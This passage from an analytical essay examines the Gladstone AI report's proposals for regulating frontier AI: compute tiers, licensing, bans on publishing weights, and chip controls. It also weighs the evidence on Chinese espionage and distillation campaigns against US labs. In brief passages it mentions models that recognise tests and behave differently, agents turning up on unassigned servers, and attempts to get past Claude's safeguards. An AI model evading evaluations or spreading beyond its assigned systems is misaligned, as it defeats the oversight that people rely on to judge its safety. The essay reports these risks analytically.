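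The boldest claim was that American controls on chip exports came "in part" from the brothers' work. The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, restricting sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. The State Department's tender for the Gladstone report appeared nineteen days later, so the commissioned research can't have influenced that rule. The government had already begun restricting sales in late August, when it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a license to sell its best products to China.

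If the brothers influenced the 2022 rule, it must have been through their earlier briefings, which Jeremie Harris says they gave to audiences ranging from working-level staff to cabinet secretaries. A clear explanation of scaling would have helped someone drafting chip controls understand why large numbers of fast chips matter so much. But many others were also pressing the government for tighter controls. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended tightening controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

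Gladstone could more plausibly have influenced the second rule, of 17 October 2023. Nvidia had responded to the first rule by selling China a chip with slower links, which kept it within the limits. The new rule dropped the test of link speed and covered that chip. Gladstone was then about nine months into its work for the State Department, which has a say in export policy, and its findings could have reached the drafters before the report was finished. But the workaround was public knowledge, so officials didn't need Gladstone to point it out. "In part" is vague enough to apply to anyone who briefed a relevant official while the rule was being drafted, and the only known support for the claim is the brothers' own account.

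## What did the report ask the US government to do, and could it have worked?

The Gladstone plan would have slowed the most powerful AI projects with temporary orders, then replaced those orders with permanent law. Harris and colleagues split the plan into five "lines of effort", which start with the executive branch and end with a treaty. They followed the principle of defense in depth, in which several controls overlap so that one failure isn't fatal. They admitted that some measures were "unprecedented" and that some recommendations might be flawed.

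### The five lines of effort

The plan begins with interim safeguards for the first one to three years. The executive branch would create an AI Observatory to keep the government up to date on AI, issue temporary rules for developers, and form an interagency task force to oversee them. It would also tighten controls on AI chips, which Gladstone thought might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety, according to TIME. One idea was to grant export licenses only for chips with built-in technology that shows whether a buyer is using them in a large training run. Gladstone acknowledged that if American rules became too heavy, foreign chip makers could gain customers and Washington could lose influence over the supply chain.

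It was unclear whether a president could impose the temporary rules. The full report listed four existing laws as possible sources of authority, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. One was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense. The report warned that these laws might not apply, in which case the government would have to ask the labs to comply voluntarily.

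The preparedness line covers working groups, training for officials and contingency plans for particular scenarios. It also includes an "indications and warnings" framework, an idea from intelligence work. Analysts decide in advance which events would signal trouble, such as an AI agent appearing on servers nobody assigned to it, and officials know whom to call if they see one.

Harris and colleagues wanted the federal government to fund safety research directly, including on alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and to set standards for developers. Some of this research could use public models, but some would need secure access to the labs' own systems, and some would be classified. The full report acknowledged that current evaluations can't cover everything a model might do, that developers can game them, and that a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently during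 it. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't rule one out.

The report's most ambitious set of proposals would have Congress create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and license AI development. Congress would also make companies liable for harm. Developers would owe a duty of care that included securing their models against theft and unauthorized use. Brazen violations, such as ignoring an order to stop, would carry criminal penalties. In an emergency, the government could suspend licenses, order a company to switch off certain abilities, or halt work across the whole field. A company could later sue for its losses if the emergency proved unjustified. Mowshowitz was nervous about the phrase "emergency powers" but thought the government needed some way to make a company stop.

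The United States would also seek international agreement on the risks, write safeguards into international law and set up an International AI Agency to check compliance. The name recalls the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A separate agreement with allies would control the supply chain for advanced chips.

In this sequence, Harris and colleagues place the new regulator in the long term, which they define as four years or more, so it would operate mainly from 2028. They also point out that the frontier labs all intended or expected to reach AGI by the end of the decade or earlier. The US would therefore have to rely mostly on the temporary safeguards during the years that worried Gladstone most, and the legal authority for those safeguards might not exist.

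### Tiers of computing power

Ideally, a licensing agency would decide who needs a license by how dangerous a model is, but nobody knows that before the model exists. Training compute is a rough substitute that officials can learn in advance, because a large run needs thousands of expensive chips and a developer has to plan it months ahead.

Once a model exists, someone can steal it or publish it, so the start of training is the last point at which a regulator can be sure of preventing both. That is a reason to regulate at this stage even though Gladstone considered training the safest part of a model's life. In their companion survey, Harris and colleagues ranked it as less risky than testing, release or continuous learning.

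The full report illustrated the idea with four tiers. Mowshowitz thought the structure was sensible but the numbers were far too low, and he offered his own.

| Tier | Gladstone's example (FLOP) | What the example rules would do | Where Mowshowitz would start the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Leave developers largely free | No change proposed |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Require a check of the model's ability | 10²⁴ |
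| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Require permission and protection of the weights | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Forbid training for now | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

GPT-3, from 2020, would fall in Tier 2, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in Tier 3.

The ability check in Tier 2 used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to medicine. A model that scored 70% would move up to Tier 3 regardless of how much compute its training had used. This would move up models trained with unusual efficiency, but many such models would have reached that score very soon. In June 2024 Google published the weights of Gemma 2, whose nine-billion-weight version scored 71% after roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP of training. That version can run on a good home computer, yet the example rules would have put it in the same tier as GPT-3.5.

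OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Mowshowitz pointed out that the usual outside estimate, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would put it in the forbidden tier. But TIME described the example cap as just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Gladstone may have used a lower estimate for these models. Either way, the rules would have banned the next generation of models.

If the cap lay below GPT-4, the government would have had to either make companies withdraw models that millions of people already used, or exempt those models and give their owners a lasting monopoly. Mowshowitz disliked both options and thought rolling back existing technology was politically impossible. He also doubted that a leak of GPT-3.5's weights would matter much, since better models would soon be available anyway.

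Gladstone's compute thresholds were low even compared with those of groups that wanted strict regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which had called in an open letter for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, drew up its own tiers a few months before Gladstone published. Its threshold for models with "potential for major harm" was 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the start of Gladstone's Tier 3.

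Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that the numbers were "only examples for illustration". He said they showed how a regulator could work out a consistent set of thresholds, and that the field was moving too quickly for any fixed number to stay current. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat any printed number as a proposal, so Gladstone should have printed the numbers it would choose.

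Harris was right about what the report says. According to its executive summary, regulators would set their own thresholds and update them. DailyAI noted that the report itself was available on request, so most readers had only news coverage or that summary to go on. But Harris's reply doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz. A regulator using the method would get numbers like these only if it thought keeping something like GPT-4 out of the wrong hands justified very large sacrifices, which Mowshowitz disputed.

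The full report's liability proposal offered a way to rely less on thresholds. A developer could choose to follow the Tier 3 rules in return for protection from strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took every precaution. A developer that thought its model was harmless could decline and accept the risk. This leaves the judgment to the people who know the model best and makes them pay if they are wrong. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Governments often deal with this by requiring insurance, an option that Mowshowitz said the report didn't mention.

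### The breakout timeline

Gladstone based its example thresholds on the breakout timeline, which is the time an actor would need to train a model equal to the current state of the art from scratch. Arms control officials use a similar idea for uranium. Negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wanted the country to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond. In the example Harris and colleagues gave, an actor would need 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions.

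A rough calculation, not Gladstone's own, shows what that means in chips. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spread evenly over 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, that is about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Nvidia's A100 chip can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, the training would take roughly 3,400 A100s. To guarantee the 18 months, a regulator would have to stop anyone without a license from using more computing power than that.

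The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. At the same efficiency, that many chips would finish in about two and a half months. A limit of 3,400 chips would have left an unlicensed group with about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI had already used.

Better algorithms shorten the timeline even if nobody buys another chip. Suppose the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a ninth of the original amount is enough, so fewer than 400 A100s could produce that result in 18 months. A group that still had all 3,400 could finish in two months.

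Something close to this happened in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V3, a model that did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. DeepSeek reported training it in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips made for the Chinese market with slower links between them. Each could do about three times as many calculations per second as an A100. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. That would have put it in Tier 3, well below the forbidden level.

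Gladstone acknowledged that controlling AI through compute could "ultimately become impractical" as algorithms improved, TIME reported. It suggested that the new agency could explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable.

One example in the full report was FlashAttention, a faster way of running a central step in language models. Harris and colleagues credited it with making training up to three times as fast. Anyone can copy a published method like this for free, which is why Gladstone worried about it. But FlashAttention came mainly from university researchers, so the government would have had to censor academic computer science as well as the labs. A compute cap would also give every developer a stronger reason to look for such methods, since efficiency would become the only legal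 way to improve. This is Goodhart's law again, because compute becomes a worse measure of danger once regulators limit it.

The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary products over time. According to Gladstone's survey, developers of leading models increased their training compute more than fourfold a year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Gladstone's example cap is the same number, but the EU imposes duties above it rather than a ban. In *AI Act Documents*, people drafting the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote that they expected the duties to cover only five to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models.

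To keep the level of danger constant, then, a regulator must keep lowering the threshold while companies whose routine products have reached it push for a higher one. Gladstone's proposed agency could have raised the threshold as evidence of safety accumulated or lowered it if tests found dangerous abilities, which is better than fixing a number in a statute. But lowering it would eventually mean regulating clusters of a few hundred chips, which many universities and mid-sized companies own. A cap could have gained a few years, and it would have been much more useful if researchers had used that time to learn how to make the models safe.

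### Outlawing the publication of weights

A breakout timeline assumes that the actor starts from scratch. Anyone who can steal or download an equivalent model needs no training time, so an 18-month barrier would offer little protection while developers could still publish their models' weights. TIME reported that Gladstone thought the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible punishment. Gladstone recommended only that they consider a ban, which is weaker than many reactions implied.

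In support, Gladstone's companion survey reports that some models with public weights were less than a year behind the best private ones in 2023, and that someone who obtained a powerful model could adapt it for use as a weapon for hundreds of dollars. If both claims are right, guarding the labs' weights protects a lead of perhaps a year, after which an attacker can download a similar model and adapt it cheaply. Adapting a model makes it more willing or better suited to help, but the attacker still needs laboratories, materials and skill to carry out many kinds of attack.

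William Falcon of Lightning AI compared the proposal to *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a state that burns books. In the posts that DailyAI reproduced, he also wrote that closed-source AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe. He gave no reasons there, but open-source developers commonly argue that outsiders can find flaws in a public model and that secrecy leaves a few companies with too much power.

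Gladstone would have agreed with some of this. Its survey discussed private development at the frontier labs as a source of catastrophic risk in its own right, and most of the licensing plan targeted those labs. But the argument about finding flaws is weaker for models than for ordinary software. Users of an open-source program become safer when they install a fix for a bug, but fixing a public model that helps with an attack doesn't stop the attacker from using the old version.

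Greg Allen, who directed an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepted that open models make it harder for policymakers to manage the risks, but he asked TIME whether a ban would just move the open-source community to Europe. Gladstone's answer was the treaty and the chip agreement, since developers abroad need advanced chips too, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. DeepSeek's success with limited hardware suggests that these measures wouldn't have prevented the development of GPT-4-level models abroad for long. They might have worked better for models that need a hundred times as much compute.

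An American ban would also have faced a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government tried to stop the mathematician Daniel Bernstein from publishing encryption code. In 1999 a three-judge appeals panel ruled that the code was protected speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question was never fully settled. A file of weights is harder for people to read than source code, which might help the government defend restrictions on weights, but blocking research papers would be much harder to defend.

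Mowshowitz thought there was no practical way to keep models as good as GPT-4 from becoming widely available. Meta proved him right in July 2024 by releasing Llama 3.1. Training the largest version took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold for the forbidden tier.

### Politics, China and proof of safety

Responding to TIME's summary of the recommendation, Allen said the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs. Its policy then was to require reporting and transparency above compute thresholds, and he expected that to continue unless there was "some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz answered that a year or two earlier, before ChatGPT changed the politics, Allen would probably have called even a reporting threshold very unlikely. Mowshowitz expected more shocks.

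Gladstone's proposals were better received by people already worried about AI. *AI Safety Action Plan*, an early reaction from that community, praised their detail, though its author had read the summary and only skimmed the rest. Mowshowitz preferred the whole plan to doing nothing, provided other countries joined in. If they didn't, he expected the example thresholds to seriously damage American competitiveness and drive developers abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He expected little harm from his own higher thresholds.

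Mowshowitz was also puzzled by how Gladstone planned to handle China. If the treaty includes China, the Chinese government needs a reason to accept limits that preserve an American lead. If the treaty leaves China out, the allies must be confident that China can't get or make enough chips to catch up while they hold themselves back. He found no answer to either problem in the report. A higher threshold makes a deal with China easier because each side gives up less, and both governments have reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls. But neither side would trust a deal without inspections, and the report called reliable verification an open problem.

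Mowshowitz thought the report had left out the best argument against regulation, which is that governments tend to do it badly. Congress rarely passes a proposal as written, and companies learn to use rules against smaller competitors. A license that costs $10 million in legal fees and testing would be a minor expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business. He still favored acting because he thought not acting would be worse.

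In June 2024 Gladstone AI asked Congress for a "Safety Forward" approach, in which developers would show with high confidence that a model is safe and secure before they start developing it. But Gladstone had explained in its full report that tests can't establish this even for a finished model. A regulator would therefore have to refuse every application for a truly new system, or relax the requirement and approve applications on the basis of paperwork that doesn't show the system is safe.

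Drug regulators avoid the dilemma by letting a company make a drug, test it on a few people and then on more, with permission required at each stage. AI regulators could do something similar by allowing a moderate increase in compute, requiring tests during and after training, and approving the next increase only after seeing the results. This fits Gladstone's idea of adjusting thresholds as evidence comes in. It would limit how much a developer could increase compute before someone outside the company examined the model, though it wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

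### What Rogan's audience heard

On Rogan's show in May 2024, the brothers proposed licensing, liability and a regulator. They appear to have left out the report's compute cap and prison terms, which had provoked the most opposition in March.

On the podcast, the brothers didn't mention that the report's example rules banned any model much larger than GPT-4, which many listeners were already using. This omission made the plan sound more moderate than it was, and a listener could easily have concluded that the brothers wanted AI companies to be licensed as airlines and nuclear plants are.

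The brothers may have picked the ideas that were easiest to explain aloud. They weren't necessarily hiding anything, since TIME had already publicized the harsher proposals and Edouard Harris regarded the cap's level as an illustration. Twelve days after the episode, Gladstone AI gave Congress a similar list. The company asked for a liability system, protection for whistleblowers, and tiered licenses for model developers, chip suppliers and data centers. Its announcement didn't mention a cap or prison.

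Licensing isn't necessarily the milder policy, though. If developers can get a license only by proving in advance that a model is safe, and nobody knows how to prove that, the licensing requirement works as a cap. How strict the brothers' plan was depended on the standard of proof, which is hard to convey in a podcast.

### What became of the proposals

Allen's prediction has held so far. As of October 2026, the United States has no legal limit on training compute, no federal agency that licenses AI models and no general law against publishing weights. Developers have far exceeded the example cap. By outside estimates, training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, took more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around twenty times as much as GPT-4.

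The federal government also dropped much of the AI policy it had when Gladstone published its report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, called the previous administration's measures "dangerous" and promised to remove regulatory barriers. As federal policy, it was nearly the opposite of Gladstone's action plan, despite the similar name. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *President Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025), counted more than 90 recommendations, including less regulation and wider distribution of open-source models.

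Gladstone's ideas about chips did better because they suited an administration that wanted to beat China. Mondaq's *The 2025 AI Action Plan* noted that the White House plan combined a preference for open-weight models with stronger export controls and checks on where chips are. Location checks can detect chips smuggled into forbidden countries, but they would not enforce a limit on training because they can't show what a chip is computing.

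The US has since tightened and then loosened its export controls. In its final days, the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world and restricted exports of private weights, but not published ones, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the A100, to approved customers in China.

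The work on preparedness remains unfinished. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the think tank IAPS whose title refers to a powerful Anthropic model, asked US intelligence agencies to develop an AI-specific "indicators and warning framework", with warning signs tied to set responses such as stronger export controls. Gladstone had asked for something very similar in 2024, and IAPS would have had little reason to ask for it if a good version already existed.

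The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does safety research, tests models and develops standards, but it doesn't issue licenses. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, before Gladstone's report came out, so the report didn't lead to its creation. By mid-2026 OpenAI wanted a stronger center that would be the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring how far AI systems were improving themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

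OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* called for federal institutions that can evaluate frontier systems, identify new risks and inform decisions about them. OpenAI also wanted to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". Like Gladstone, it held that officials need their own technical knowledge and flexible standards. But its proposal fell far short of letting an agency forbid a training run, a power OpenAI had an obvious interest in avoiding.

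States went further than Washington in making rules binding. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers took up SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology reported that OpenAI wanted Congress to turn these measures into national law and then stop states from adding their own. The state measures are a light version of Gladstone's fourth line, because a developer must explain what it is doing and may face penalties if it doesn't, but it doesn't need permission to train a model.

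Congress has begun to consider stronger powers. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) mentioned a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. Such a power resembles the emergency powers in Gladstone's plan. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also drafted a Great American AI Act.

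There is still no International AI Agency with power to inspect the labs. The federation noted that leading scientists had called for a new international body to contain AI risks, more than two years after Gladstone proposed one.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor would be an improvement if it can see unreleased models and publish what it finds. But the accord most resembles the fallback in Gladstone's first line of effort, in which the government asks the labs to restrain themselves because it can't or won't compel them. The brothers had told Rogan that competition would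 make such promises hard to keep.

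## Were they right about Chinese espionage and weak security at AI companies?

The brothers expected competing labs to skimp on security, among other costs, and in 2024 they said China was already benefiting. According to them, at least one nation-state had tried to get the weights of a leading model. They said researchers at one lab joked about working for an adversary's top AI lab, because the adversary was spying on everything they did. They also said that the Chinese state could steal and absorb more or less whatever it wanted, that open-weight releases gave it a second source of American technology, and that China was about two years behind.

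The stories of the attempted theft and the joke come only from unnamed insiders, and the brothers didn't name the lab in either, so outsiders can't check them. The joke is also weak evidence of spying, because it shows only that staff distrusted their own security. The claim about the Chinese state's abilities is the brothers' judgment, based partly on such interviews and partly on China's known record of stealing technology. Anyone can test the other two claims against published models.

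The claims are also in some tension. If China could take and use whatever it wanted, it shouldn't have been two years behind. Its spies may not have shared what they stole with Chinese companies, or those companies may have lacked the chips to build on it, but in either case China wasn't making much use of it.

A year later, the brothers described the same investigation in stronger terms. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that lab insiders had told them nation-states were "regularly" stealing leading models' weights. The brothers also named China as the adversary in the joke. They may have felt free to disclose more by then, but their earlier claim of "at least one attempt" was much weaker than a claim of regular theft, and they gave no example of a successful theft.

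They were more specific about poor security habits. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. A spy could exploit that, but it doesn't show that one did.

A Chinese company or agency can benefit from an American model in several ways, and a defense against one may not stop the others.

| Route | What the rival gets | What could prevent it |
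|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A working copy of the model | Isolated storage and strict limits on copying |
| Stealing know-how | Chip designs, code or training methods | Monitoring what insiders copy and limiting who knows what |
| Distillation | The model's answers, to train another model on | Checking who customers are and spotting bulk use |
| Using open-weight models | A model that its developer published | Not publishing it |

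### The engineer who copied Google's files

The best public evidence of theft from a leading AI company is the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. They contained know-how rather than model weights, so anyone who had the files would still have needed to obtain chips, build a data center and train a model.

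While Ding was copying files, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

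The case reflects badly on Google's security. According to the original indictment, Ding avoided detection partly by pasting material into a note-taking program and converting the notes to PDF files before uploading them. The uploads went on for a year, and Google discovered them only after he had resigned. Few companies have more experience of computer security than Google, so the case supports the brothers' warnings about insiders better than any of their anonymous quotations.

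The Ding case gives much less support to their claims about the Chinese state. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, and the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as for China's benefit. The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence and let the trade-secret convictions stand.

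According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the ruling described an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. At sentencing on 1 September, the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". He sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

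On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. It can do this without convincing a jury that anyone meant to help the Chinese government. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, the department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding, which MiraclePlus denies. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets.

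The acquittal doesn't prove that the Chinese state had no interest in Ding. The judge's ruling concerned what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and he applied to a government-backed program for attracting technical talent after that, in late 2023. Still, the public evidence suggests that he was trying to get rich with his employer's secrets, and the Chinese state could benefit from that without directing him.

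### Break-ins at OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2024, about six weeks after the brothers' first appearance on Rogan's show, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed new technology, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

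The break-in was a theft of know-how, with no evidence of Chinese involvement. But it became public more than a year later, so the absence of other reported break-ins isn't much reassurance. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep out China and other adversaries. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked information and that the memo wasn't the reason.

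Harris and Harris also cite deceptive emails that Chinese hackers sent to OpenAI employees. OpenAI disclosed the campaign in October 2024 and said its defenses had blocked the emails. The disclosure is good evidence that Chinese hackers targeted the company, but not that they succeeded.

The strongest evidence of what Chinese hackers can do comes from outside the AI labs. In 2023 a group linked to the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft digital key and used it to read the email of senior American officials. A US government review board later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main provider of computing power. If state hackers could get through Microsoft's defenses, it was reasonable to doubt that a much younger company could keep them out.

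### How well would a lab have to guard its weights?

Also in May 2024, the RAND Corporation published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It describes 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 routine operations by the most capable state agencies. Level 5 should withstand those agencies' top-priority operations, which could involve a thousand people, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

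Asking which level a lab has reached is more precise than asking whether it is secure, because a lab at level 3 might have stopped Ding but could still lose its weights to a determined government. Nevo and colleagues thought that no lab could reach level 5 at the time and that getting there would take help from national security agencies.

Harris and Harris think a superintelligence, meaning a system much more capable than humans at all tasks, would need level 5. The weights would sit on a completely isolated network. Staff would inspect devices routinely, and the hardware would block most communication. The machines would also run with random noise or delays, because an attacker can sometimes work out what a computer is processing from its power use or timing. A former officer of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, told the brothers that reaching this standard would be "really hard".

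A large model takes a long time to steal if the lab limits how fast data can leave its servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about eleven and a half days to copy it, which gives the lab time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025.

The same trick doesn't protect ideas. Researchers told the brothers that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If so, a lab could lose much of its lead even if nobody stole its weights.

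Anthropic's public policy also supports part of the brothers' case. Anthropic was one of the more cautious labs, but the security standard it adopted in May 2025 didn't aim to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company, the attackers who worried the brothers most. The exclusion wasn't an admission that anyone had broken in, and Anthropic argued that the models concerned weren't dangerous enough to need more protection.

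### Learning from a model's answers

The most detailed accusations against Chinese AI companies concern distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to produce cheaper versions. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the developer doesn't need the original model's code or weights. A lab that sells its model's answers therefore can't prevent distillation by securing the weights.

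In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic report named seven Chinese labs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It said Alibaba's operators added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Alibaba's Qwen models on the results. Moonshot allegedly sent some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers without telling them.

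If each exchange had 2,000 fragments of text, Alibaba's exchanges would total about 300 billion fragments, or about 2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model from scratch. But developers use distilled answers mainly at a later stage, to teach a trained model skills such as reasoning, and that takes much less text. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had greatly improved several small models with about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. Distillation can therefore save a company a lot of work, though the company still needs chips and an expensive model of its own to start from.

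On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six companies, called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is different from having ordered it.

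Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with their stronger claims.

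China called the allegations "unfounded accusations" and said distillation was common in the industry. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders can't inspect its records. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) noted that American companies had trained their own models on pirated books. It also cited a report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, had used answers from a Moonshot model. Both are fair points about hypocrisy, but they don't excuse using fake accounts to get around a ban.

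The agencies advised labs to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Such defenses can help. Anthropic said that another Chinese lab, Zhipu, gave up on Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, after finding its safeguards hard to get past, and turned to an older model, Opus 4.6. But altered answers may also reach honest customers whom the lab suspects by mistake, and Chinese companies can still buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

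The distillation campaigns partly support the brothers, because they suggest that Chinese companies wanted American models' abilities badly enough to break rules on a huge scale. But they also count against the idea that those companies already had the weights. Alibaba would have had little reason to send Claude 151 million requests if it could run its own copy. Chinese intelligence might hold stolen weights without sharing them, but then the theft wouldn't explain why Chinese companies are competitive.

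### How far behind is China?

The brothers were right that China could use open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military questions. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. Most Chinese developers who built on Llama did so lawfully, so better security at American labs would not have stopped them.

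Tom's Hardware noted that by 2026 Chinese companies were publishing the weights of many of their own flagship models. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore deny China much less now than it would have in 2024.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The lag had varied between four and fourteen months, so the brothers' figure of two years was probably too high even when they gave it.

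Chinese companies may have been more than seven months behind, because developers can tune a model for well-known tests and American labs often have better models that they haven't released. Still, the gap was small enough that American companies could have lost their lead by slowing down for two years, as some of Gladstone's 2024 proposals might have required.

Chinese researchers deserve some of the credit for closing the gap. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a twelfth of the compute that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model and got broadly comparable results. Harris and Harris say that three of DeepSeek's published techniques made training more than ten times as efficient. They also call Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage".

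They could correctly reply that a lab may invent some methods and steal others, and nobody outside DeepSeek can trace where every idea came from. But American labs can download Chinese open-weight models and compare them with their own private ones, and none has publicly reported finding copied weights. The commerce ministry's claim that China's progress is entirely its own work is hard to believe if even some of the distillation accusations are true.

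Secrecy also has a downside for the United States. Harris and Harris acknowledge that American developers learned from the techniques DeepSeek published, but they say American labs "shouldn't return the favor". That advice makes sense if the United States has most of the valuable ideas. As China catches up, American companies have more to lose if everyone stops sharing.

### From licenses to counter-espionage

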